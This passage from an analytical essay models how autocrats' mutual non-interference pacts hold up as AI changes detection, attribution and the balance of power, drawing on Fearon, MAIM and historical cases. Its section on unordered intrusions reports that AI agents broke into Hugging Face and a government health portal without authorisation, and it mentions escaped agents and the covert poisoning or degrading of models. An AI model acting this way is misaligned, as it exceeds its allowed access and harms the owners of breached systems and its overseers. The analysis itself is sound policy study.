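Greater certainty can be harmful. Suppose A retaliates whenever he is at least 60 per cent sure, and his investigators usually stop when they are 70 per cent sure. In 100 such cases he punishes 70 guilty rulers and 30 innocent ones. He then buys a better system that continues investigating. In 40 of the cases it makes him 95 per cent sure, but in the other 60 his confidence drops to about 53 per cent, so he does nothing. He now punishes 38 of the 70 guilty rulers and only two innocent ones. His decisions are much fairer, but a ruler considering a plot has less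 to fear.

A could promise in advance to retaliate on weaker evidence, and Baliga and his colleagues found that this commitment can improve deterrence. The policy would be alarming between nuclear powers, because a ruler who kept the promise would sometimes punish a partner he thought was probably innocent.

### Proving one's innocence

A ruler falsely accused of cheating could let his accuser inspect, but he may refuse for fear of what else the inspection might reveal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word without revealing so much that it endangers the state. Often no level of monitoring does both. They find this obstacle in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

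Iraq is the closest of these to a pact that protects regimes. The security services that guarded Saddam Hussein also guarded his weapons secrets, so inspectors investigating the weapons could learn how he was protected. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspectors' presence to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Saddam had many bad reasons to obstruct inspections, but his fear that they would help foreigners reach him had some basis.

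A ruler who ran his police and army with AI might have to expose even more. To prove that his systems had not written to his partner's colonels, he might have to open their records. Those records could reveal which of his own officers his systems flag as possibly disloyal, how they detect conspiracies, and which ministries they monitor poorly, all of which would be very useful to an inspector who wanted to plan a coup.

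In the model, inspection can be useless if it also helps the inspectors' own side plot more successfully. Suppose a ruler traces 5 per cent of failed plots, and his partner's plots have a 10 per cent chance of success. The pact is not safe, because he would need to trace 9 per cent. The two rulers then agree to inspect each other, which raises the share he traces to 30 per cent. That would be more than enough if the partner's chance of success stayed at 10 per cent. But if the partner's inspectors learn enough to raise that chance to 30 per cent, the ruler needs to trace 36 per cent, so the pact is still not safe.

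An autocracy would find it hard to show inspectors only the harmless parts of its AI. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that monitoring would intrude deeply into military and economic secrets. An autocrat might use the same model to sort tax returns, watch his own generals and study his neighbour's. Technical methods of checking limits on AI without revealing everything might ease the problem, but they would have to satisfy rulers who trust very few people.

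### Russia, China and the hackers

The information security agreement that Russia and China signed in Moscow on 8 May 2015 is probably the closest thing to a modern non-interference pact about hidden action. Journalists called it a non-aggression pact for cyberspace. The two governments promised not to carry out computer attacks on each other, and they listed interference in a state's internal affairs and the destabilising of its politics among the threats they would face together. The agreement provided for consultations and exchanges of information but not for inspectors.

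Reports of Chinese hacking in Russia continued. In 2016, Bloomberg reported that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had seen a sharp rise in Chinese attacks on Russian industries, including defence and aviation. In May 2022, the Israeli company Check Point described a campaign against research institutes belonging to Rostec, Russia's state defence group, and attributed it to hackers working for the Chinese state. In June 2025, The New York Times reported on an internal document in which a counter-intelligence unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, called China "the enemy" and described efforts to resist its spying.

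These reports are weaker evidence of a broken pact than they may seem. The companies inferred who the attackers were from their tools, targets and methods, all of which others can imitate. China routinely denies such accusations. The hackers also seem to have been stealing secrets rather than trying to bring down the Russian government. Still, a spy who can read a ministry's files may also be able to damage its network, so a government that discovers him cannot know whether he would have done so.

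### When exposure changes little

Neither of these pacts ended when evidence of cheating appeared. After the discovery at Gorongosa, Mozambique suspended its work in the joint security commission but did not renounce the accord, and in 1988 the two governments agreed to revive it. Russia and China have drawn closer since 2015.

Mozambique stayed in the accord largely because it was weak. It could not punish South Africa, and renouncing the accord would have freed South Africa to support RENAMO openly. The papers also gave Machel a diplomatic advantage that he might have lost by leaving. Botha's talk of technical violations helped both sides in a way, since a government can forgive a technical violation more easily than a policy of overthrowing it.

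Russia had different motives, because after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it relied heavily on China to buy its oil and supply goods that Western countries would no longer sell. Losing that trade would have hurt Russia far more than losing some research papers to Chinese hackers. Its security service could also act quietly against Chinese agents, and keeping accusations private let both governments carry on. A public accusation would have obliged the Kremlin to respond.

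The extended model leaves this out because it assumes that a victim who traces a plot always retaliates. If the victim traces 30 per cent of failed plots but ignores three out of four of those, a failed plot has only a 7.5 per cent chance of being punished. With a 10 per cent chance of success and the usual stakes, the plotter should go ahead. A pact can therefore last a long time because its members do not enforce it, so its age is a poor measure of how well they have kept their promises.

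Neither case tested the limits of this tolerance. Russia could put up with spying because its government was not in danger. A ruler who found that his partner had recruited the commander of his palace guard would be much less likely to overlook it for the sake of oil revenues. After being forgiven for years, the partner may no longer know how much the ruler will tolerate.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

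AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, add another way for a government to be wrong about who attacked it. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, about nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

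Nine days is quick for an investigation but would feel very long to a ruler who thought a coup had begun. This case was also easier than one between rival governments would be, because the company that built the agents could examine its own records and admitted what it found. A secret service whose AI agents had escaped might prefer to say nothing. One that had ordered an intrusion could now claim its software had acted alone, which nobody would have believed ten years ago.

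The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents of this kind. Only one of these rivals is an autocracy, but two autocrats in a pact would have the same need for it. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence", and Beijing announced one for AI incidents. Neither government's wording defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

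Such a channel could help most in the first hours after an intrusion, when the victim has detected it but cannot tell whether it was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, because otherwise the official who answers a call may know less about the incident than the caller.

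But a guilty government would also call and say the intrusion was an accident. Suppose that half of all intrusions are accidents, and that innocent governments call to say so in 90 per cent of cases and guilty ones in 60 per cent. A call then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent.

A warning is much stronger evidence of an accident if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, because a guilty government that sent one would expose its own operation. If innocent governments warn early in 40 per cent of cases and guilty ones in 5 per cent, an early warning raises the chance that the incident was an accident from 50 to 89 per cent. A duty to report one's own incidents promptly would therefore build more trust than a hotline for answering accusations.

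Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and they seem to have settled none of this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Trump then told reporters the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or how they would apply. When a television interviewer asked what the minimum safeguards would involve, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

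In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes the most specific result, an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This might reduce the risk of an accidental war. But a foreign government cannot see whether a person or a machine approved an order, so the promise has the same weakness as a promise not to plot. It also does not cover a quiet intrusion into a ministry, because that is not a major military operation.

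### Does AI help the hider or the investigator?

AI probably helps investigators detect interference more than it helps a foreign service hide it, at least inside an entrenched regime. A foreign service has to get past the regime's surveillance every time it contacts an officer, and it cannot easily test its messages without risking discovery.

The outlook for identifying attackers looks worse. Analysts have often identified hackers by their habits, such as the hours they work, the code they reuse and the mistakes they make in a foreign language. An AI system can write new code for each attack, work at any hour and deliberately make mistakes typical of another country's hackers. AI can also help analysts compare far more attacks than before, but this is of little use if the attacks have nothing in common. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes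 a large missile strike, whose source would be obvious, from sabotage, assassination and cyber-attacks, which might remain covert and so escape punishment.

AI may do the most damage to a government's ability to prove cheating. The Gorongosa diaries were persuasive partly because they would have been hard to forge. If a government presented similar papers today, or a recording of its partner's spy chief, the partner would say AI had made them up, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether that was true. This would matter less between two rulers who can each check the facts privately than in a larger pact, where the victim has to convince the other members.

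If this is right, AI will lead rulers to discover more plots without being able to tell who is behind them. Baliga and his colleagues warn that such a change can weaken deterrence. But this judgement about AI rests on very little evidence, since no public record compares how often governments detect and solve covert plots with and without advanced AI.

AI also reduces the number of people who know about a plot. If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any year, the chance that at least one talks that year is 39 per cent with 50 people and 5 per cent with five. Defectors and careless aides have exposed many operations that investigators would never have solved, and a ruler who replaces most of his plotters with software has far fewer such people to fear. But a foreign service that copies the software's records may discover the whole operation at once.

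## Acting before the partner becomes untouchable

In the earlier examples, rulers broke the pact because they hoped to gain something. A ruler who is content with what he has may also break it if he thinks his partner will soon be untouchable, meaning safe from subversion by outsiders. He can threaten the partner today, but perhaps not in two years. Political scientists have a theory of why states go to war in this situation, and much of it also applies to coups and sabotage.

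### Why a fair deal today may not be enough

Two states in a dispute could both do better by dividing what they want according to their chances of winning, without fighting the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, who later argued that AI is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence, asked why states sometimes fail to do this. One of his answers is a commitment problem between a rising state and a declining one. It has five premises:

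1. The two states divide something valuable every year, and either can go to war over it.
2. Both know each side's chance of winning, and both know that these chances will soon shift towards the rising state.
3. The winner of a war decides the division for ever, but fighting is costly.
4. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand more, because the declining state will accept anything slightly better than a war it would probably lose.
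5. Nobody can force the rising state to keep a promise to demand less.

The rising state can offer at most everything in dispute this year. If that does not make up for all the worse years to come, the declining state attacks now.

Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year and p₂ its chance from next year on. Let c be the cost of war to the declining state, spread evenly over every year and measured as a share of what is in dispute. With δ as the discount factor, the declining state attacks when

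δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ).

Fearon's own formula has (1 − δ)² on the right because he counts the cost of war as a single sum.

Suppose δ = 0.9, c = 0.2, and the rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today. A war now would give the declining state an average of 0.6 a year minus the cost of 0.2, or 4 in total. If the rising state's chance will be 60 per cent next year, the declining state can get at most 1 this year and 0.2 in each later year, or 2.8 in total, so it attacks. Any rise to above 47 per cent would be enough to make it attack.

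As Fearon puts it, the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later. It does not expect the other state to attack, and it does not misjudge its rival, since both sides know each other's strength and aims.

Fearon finds this fear in Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914. Their leaders expected a stronger Russia to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could unsettle Austria-Hungary from within. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

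How large the shift must be to prompt an attack depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and takes everything the two sides save by avoiding war. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps those savings and has more to lose by fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute and δ is still 0.9, the rising state's chance of winning a war would have to jump from 40 per cent to more than 72 per cent. Even if the declining state were extremely patient, that chance would have to reach 65 per cent. A ruler who expects his partner to dictate terms once the partner is secure is closer to the declining state in Fearon's model.

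The speed of the shift also matters. In Fearon's version, a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in one year leads to an attack, but a rise of five points a year over four years does not. In the slower case, the rising state would have to leave the other at least 85 per cent of what is in dispute in the first year, but it could make up for each small loss as it occurred. If AI squeezed four years of change into one, the rising state would have too little time to do this.

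These models treat a state as one person, but a war can benefit a ruler while it harms his country. Powell shows that this can happen when victory helps the ruler stay in power. Suppose a ruler has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. He receives 90 per cent of his state's gains if he stays in office and 10 per cent if he loses office at home, while defeat leaves him nothing. If his chance of staying in office is 50 per cent in peacetime and 90 per cent after a victory, he will accept peace only if he gets at least 79 per cent of what is in dispute. The neighbour will give at most 68 per cent, so they fight.

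If AI had already made a ruler's hold on power 95 per cent safe in peacetime and 99 per cent safe after a victory, he would settle for 50 per cent. An entrenched ruler therefore has little need to fight a war to stay in power at home. His remaining fear, of foreigners, is the one a pact is meant to relieve.

### What an untouchable partner could do

Fearon's rising state demands more, but it doesn't try to eliminate the other. A partner who has become untouchable might go further and remove the ruler who once threatened him. Let r be the chance that he does. A ruler who loses power gets nothing, so keeping the pact is now worth 1 − r per period on average. With s again as a plot's chance of success, and v and h as the value of each later period after success or failure, acting now pays when

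s > (1 − r − h)/(v − h).

With v = 1.5 and h = 0.4, the threshold falls quickly as r rises:

| Chance that the secure partner removes you (r) | Chance of success needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 60% or more | Any chance is enough |

The first row gives the same threshold as before, so a partner who becomes safe from overthrow but remains harmless gives a ruler no new reason to strike. But a ruler who already wanted to overthrow him, and was waiting for better odds, would have to act before the opportunity disappeared.

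The danger comes from a partner who can attack and can no longer be punished. In the earlier model, a plotter who loses nothing by failing will try even when he is unlikely to succeed. Even modest means make him dangerous. If he has a 5 per cent chance of removing you each year and your discount factor is 0.9, the pact is worth only 0.69 a year, about the same as if r were 30 per cent.

But a regime that outsiders cannot subvert may still have something to lose by attacking its partner. Its cities could be vulnerable to nuclear weapons, or it might depend on the partner's oil or ports, and either would make it less likely to attack. A ruler deciding whether to strike first should therefore consider what his partner will be able to do and what will still deter it, as well as how safe it will be from subversion.

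A distant danger affects the decisions of patient rulers most. If the partner will become untouchable in five years and r is 30 per cent, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 needs a 38 per cent chance of success to justify acting now. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 needs 54 per cent, because he hardly cares what will happen in five years. An entrenched autocrat therefore has more reason to worry about his partner's future strength than one who may soon lose power.

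### Two rulers in a hurry to be safe

If two rulers became untouchable on the same day, neither could overthrow the other afterwards and r would be zero for both. They are more likely to get there at different times, and the danger grows with the gap. Suppose the ruler who becomes secure first has a 5 per cent chance each year of removing the other until the other is secure too. Over a two-year gap, this adds up to about 10 per cent, and the slower ruler needs a 46 per cent chance of success to justify acting beforehand. Over ten years it adds up to 40 per cent, and he needs only 18 per cent. (These figures ignore discounting.)

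The slower ruler will try to catch up. He may buy more computing power, replace officers he distrusts with software and search harder for foreign agents. To his partner, this can look like preparation for a plot, especially if the systems he uses to monitor his own officers could also be used to contact his partner's. His partner then speeds up his own efforts, even though both may only want to be safe.

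Each ruler must also consider what the other fears. Suppose A and B could each organise a plot with a 40 per cent chance of success, and each puts r at 10 per cent. The threshold is 45 per cent, so neither acts. But A wonders whether B is already plotting. If B is, A faces a 40 per cent risk of losing power soon, as well as the later danger. A should strike first if he thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that B is plotting. B can work this out, so he has a reason to suspect A, which in turn makes A's suspicion of B more reasonable.

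Fearon compares a similar situation to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Expecting to meet many times doesn't help them keep the peace, since the one who gets shot cannot retaliate.

However, Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. Leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was large, but after years of peace with the same weapons, they did not conclude that one side would always want to attack. Rulers with fast-changing AI would have less experience of peace with the same technology to reassure them.

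Fearon also thinks that two states should be able to settle the matter by talking if each would keep the peace as long as the other did. A and B are in this position, but a ruler who was planning a coup would offer the same assurances as one who was not, so it would take more than talk to make those assurances believable.

### Shifts that nobody can see clearly

In Fearon's model, rulers know how much stronger the other side will be next year. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped this assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. If a rival can see that decision, its threat of war deters the investment and keeps the peace. If the rival cannot see it, a state may invest secretly, hoping to reveal the weapons only once it has them. The rival knows this and may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro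 applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his partner is secretly building a system that would make him untouchable, and that r would be 60 per cent if the system existed. The overall r is 30 per cent, so the ruler acts if a plot has more than a 27 per cent chance of success. He first orders his spies to investigate. They would find such a system 60 per cent of the time if it existed, but they find nothing. The chance that it exists falls to 29 per cent, and the threshold for acting rises to 39 per cent. If his plot has a 40 per cent chance of success, he still goes ahead, although his partner is probably innocent.

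Debs and Monteiro also found that states are more likely to attack an innocent rival when preventive war is more effective, because they need less suspicion to justify attacking. If AI makes plots more effective, autocracies in a pact may likewise need less suspicion to plot against a partner, and so may be more likely to target an innocent one.

Their solution doesn't suit AI well. A government can plausibly give up a secret weapons plant, but much of AI progress comes from companies with ordinary commercial reasons to invest. Because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, a ruler might have to give up both to reassure his partner, which he is unlikely to do.

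### Why a plot may tempt where a war does not

Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive. In the example with a 40 per cent chance for the rising state and a discount factor of 0.9, a war that does the declining state damage every year worth half of what is in dispute is not worth starting, whatever happens to the balance of power. Fighting would get it no more than taking everything this year and nothing afterwards. Any nuclear war would probably do far more damage than that.

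A plot takes fewer resources, and the victim may not know who was behind it. Defences may do little to prevent plots. Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that making an attack likely to fail deters it only if a failed attempt would leave the attacker worse off, and that some attacks on AI projects would take very little investment.

But a plot may come too late. It can take years to recruit officers, and if AI capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Most foreign plots have failed, as the American record shows. Removing the partner might not solve the problem, since his successor would inherit the data centres and the engineers, and might have a new reason to fear whoever had killed his predecessor.

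The ruler could instead attack the partner's AI programme. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, models, researchers and investors as possible targets. The attacks could range from missile strikes to sabotage that the partner mistakes for an accident. They would mostly delay him. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month delay leaves him with about a third of the capability he would otherwise have had, but he then progresses as fast as before. Holding him back for two years would take four such delays. If he has a 25 per cent chance of tracing each attack, he has a 68 per cent chance of tracing at least one of the four.

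### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of such sabotage could make AI development safer. They call this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They argue that a great power would see its survival at risk if a rival came close to building AI far beyond human ability, whether or not the rival kept control of it. The threatened power would therefore disable the project, perhaps by secretly degrading the training of a model or by destroying equipment. Since everyone would expect this, nobody would try to gain a monopoly on such AI.

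Delaney splits the argument into three steps and puts a probability on each. As mentioned earlier, he gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly to take away nearly all its power. If so, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that China would act to delay American AI, and succeed in delaying it by at least six months. He thinks the United States would then be about 60 per cent likely to back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

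Much of his doubt concerns when to act. A nuclear strike is a clear event, but a rival can enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time without crossing an obvious line. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the risk probably makes it more careful. A state could also start with cyber-attacks and minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were before either side did anything worse.

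The rival might move its data centres underground or train its models at many sites. But computing is still concentrated in a few places, Delaney notes, and a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model or merely claim to have done so. A believable claim of sabotage might be especially effective against an autocrat whose police and army relied on AI, because it could make him distrust the system that kept him in power.

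Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, raised objections to the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Mazarr summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify a war, and that a state would have a reason to hurry because it could prevent an attack if it reached superintelligence first.

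They think the worst problem is that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack by mistake. Mazarr argues that MAIM would also reverse the logic of Cold War deterrence by making striking first a standing policy. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could prevent the other from retaliating, so neither had reason to strike first.

Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and to arrive in different fields at different times. If he is right, no single moment will give one state absolute dominance. In Fearon's model, such a slow shift in power leaves room for bargaining. But security against subversion may improve in larger jumps than AI in general. A ruler who switches on a system that monitors every officer could become much safer within a month, even if the models behind it had improved gradually.

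Powell's work suggests that such a jump would have to be fairly large to cause a war. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger, and they never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Conceding a mountain pass or river could change it suddenly, and in Fearon's version even a small jump could lead very patient states to war. Powell found that if war always destroys a fixed share of what is in dispute, only a larger jump is sure to cause fighting. If that share is one fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

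The RAND objections are convincing about open strikes on a great power, but weaker about quiet sabotage, which needs only a few well-chosen targets and is deniable. It is reasonable to expect some sabotage even if mutual sabotage would not keep the peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other if they choose only once. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated choices or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Only shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, might create conditions for cooperation.

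Mutual sabotage is also difficult for autocrats in a pact because they cannot credibly promise never to sabotage each other's regimes while relying on the threat of sabotage to restrain each other's AI. A pact that allowed attacks on AI research but forbade attacks on police systems would help only if the two used different computers. Otherwise, an attempt to slow the partner's research could look like the start of a coup.

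### Would the leader or the follower strike?

Fearon's declining state acts to stop its rival from getting ahead, which suggests that the ruler who is behind in AI should be the more dangerous one. Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a different conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines three scenarios involving AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. They consider war unlikely, but think a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on such AI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this comparison to preventive attacks in general, so it may also cover some acts short of war.

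The illustrative model gives a similar ranking. In the earlier example, a ruler with four times his partner's AI capability had a 31 per cent chance of overthrowing him, compared with 10 per cent between equals. The partner, with a quarter of the leader's capability, would have about a 3 per cent chance. If both put r at 30 per cent, a plot needs a 27 per cent chance of success to be worth trying, so the leader acts and the follower does not. The follower would need to put his chance of being removed above 57 per cent before he acted.

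This comparison treats the leader as a declining power, which he is if his partner is catching up. He has an advantage he can use now and knows he will lose, whereas the follower is afraid but has weak tools. A desperate follower could still be dangerous. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' AI, because it has little hope of competing. In a pact between the two, Russia might therefore have the stronger motive for sabotage, even though China would have the better means.

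Others worry more about the follower. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race for it makes war between great powers more likely. A ruler who thinks a lead would let him dominate his partner should expect his partner to think so too.

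All of these arguments depend on what leaders believe. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responds to Burdette and Demelash's paper by asking whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, since the warning itself could make an attack more likely (Clark 2025). He notes that most people would immediately reject withholding this information, but he does not think that settles the question. An adviser to an already suspicious autocrat might face the same dilemma.

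So far, these beliefs do not seem common among the people who would have to act on them. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest rather than to soon fall seriously behind. He admits that a single dramatic threshold could change this.

### Moscow and Beijing, 1964 to 1969

Before AI, nuclear weapons came closest to making a regime untouchable, at least by invasion. Some leaders considered acting before a rival had many of them. President Eisenhower never started a war with the Soviet Union, but in a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, he worried about the cost of deterring it indefinitely. If the cost became too great, he wrote, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment.

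The Soviet Union faced a similar choice about China. In their 1950 treaty of alliance, the two countries had promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, but by the early 1960s their communist parties were openly hostile. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader on 14 October 1964, and China tested its first atomic bomb two days later.

In November, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, went to Moscow to see whether relations could improve. According to Chinese accounts, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a member of the delegation at a reception that the Soviets had got rid of Khrushchev and the Chinese should now get rid of Mao Zedong. When Zhou protested, the new Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, apologised and said Malinovsky had been drunk.

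The remark is poor evidence of a real plot, but it shows how little can damage trust in a promise of non-interference. Mao already feared that his colleagues might oust him as Khrushchev's had ousted Khrushchev. If a Soviet minister would say such a thing to Chinese officials in public, Mao had reason to wonder what others were saying in private. Soviet influence among Chinese officials was shrinking by then, and the purges of the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, further reduced Moscow's chances of replacing Mao.

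In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. Other governments received similar hints. The American reaction was discouraging, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September. Border talks began in October, and the Soviet Union did not attack the sites.

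It is unclear how seriously Soviet leaders considered an attack. They may have spread the rumours mainly to frighten China into negotiating, and if so, it worked. A strike might have destroyed the main sites but missed some bombs, and could have led to a long war with the world's most populous country. China was hostile but could do little to bring down the Soviet government. In the model's terms, s was uncertain, h was very low and r was small, so waiting was the better choice.

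China later built nuclear forces that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying. It did not use this safety to overthrow the Soviet regime, but it moved closer to the United States, which weakened the Soviet position. Moscow got something like the less favourable peace in Fearon's theory and survived it for two decades. Waiting would have been more dangerous for Moscow if China had had an AI system that could reach Soviet officers from Beijing.

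### Algiers, 1975, and the invasion of Iran

Iraq and Iran had a pact closer to the kind discussed here. At Algiers on 6 March 1975, the Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, settled a border dispute and agreed to stop subversives from crossing the border in either direction. Iraq accepted a border along the deepest channel of the Shatt al-Arab, the river between the two countries. In return, Iran stopped helping the Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq, whose revolt collapsed within weeks.

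Both sides largely kept this bargain while the Shah ruled. In October 1978, Iraq even expelled the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini at the Shah's request. Khomeini moved to France and from there led the revolution that brought down the monarchy a few months later. Iraq's compliance with the pact did not save the Shah from his own people, and it made an enemy of Iran's next ruler.

Iran's new leaders called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam, who became president in July 1979. Many Iraqis were Shia Muslims, like most Iranians, while Saddam's inner circle was mainly Sunni. In April 1980, militants tried to kill his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Saddam's government blamed a Shia party with ties to Iran, executed the leading Shia cleric Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, and expelled tens of thousands of people to Iran.

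Iran was also temporarily weak. Its new rulers had purged the officer corps, and the United States had stopped supplying weapons and spare parts. But Iran had about three times Iraq's population and would probably recover. Saddam therefore faced a partner who wanted to remove him and would be harder to resist later, so his r was high and rising while his s seemed unusually good.

Iraq seems to have tried subversion before war. In July 1980, the Iranian government uncovered a coup plot among military officers, and Iraq reportedly supported the exiles behind it. On 17 September, Saddam declared the Algiers Agreement void, and he invaded Iran five days later.

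Historians disagree about how much fear drove Saddam Hussein to invade Iran. He also wanted full control of the Shatt al-Arab and hoped to become the leading figure in the Arab world, so Iran's weakness may have tempted him even if its revolutionaries had left him alone. The two motives are hard to separate because a preventive attack and a greedy one both make most sense when the enemy is weak.

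Saddam's invasion helped entrench a regime that had still been insecure when he attacked. Many Iranians rallied to their new government, which used the war to crush its opponents at home. By 1982 Iran had driven the Iraqi army out of most of the territory it had taken. The war lasted until 1988, killed hundreds of thousands of people and left the border roughly where it had been.

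## How earlier pacts fared when power shifted

Iraq and Iran are only one case, remembered because it ended in a long war. To learn how often promises between states fail when power shifts, political scientists have collected hundreds of treaties and recorded how each one ended. Most of their data concern military alliances, whose members promise to fight for one another, or at least to stay neutral or consult. Those promises differ from a promise to leave a partner's regime alone, but alliances are much better documented.

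### When allies break their promises

Early research suggested that states could expect their allies to join them in a war only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) questioned this estimate, because many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war may still be keeping its promise. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds compared what allies did with what their treaties required, and found that they kept their promises about 75 per cent of the time. States were more likely to break a promise if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Great powers and non-democracies also broke more promises than other states, which is discouraging for a pact between autocratic great powers.

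Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, tracked what became of 304 alliances between two states, including those that war never tested. Governments signed these treaties between 1816 and 1989, and in 64 per cent of them neither member was a democracy. Members violated or renounced 105 of the alliances and renegotiated 75. Another 47 ran their course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or had given way to new treaties with the same main obligations.

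For each year of each alliance, Leeds and Savun checked whether either member's share of world power had risen or fallen by more than 10 per cent since the signing. They then used a Cox model to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the risk that an alliance would end at a given moment. The table shows their main results, with some coefficients converted into percentages.

| Change or feature | Risk of any early end | Risk of violation | Risk of renegotiation |
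|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power changed by more than 10% | +88% | +154% | No clear effect |
| A member's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | No clear effect |
| The outside threat to a member fell by more than 30% | +62% | No clear effect | +67% (weak evidence) |
| One member was a major power and the other a minor one | −54% | −59% | −46% |
| The treaty also covered non-military matters | −32% | −62% | No clear effect |

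An alliance could still last a long time after power shifted. If it had a 5 per cent chance of ending early in any year, an 88 per cent increase in that risk would raise it to 9.4 per cent, and the alliance's chance of surviving ten years would fall from 60 to 37 per cent.

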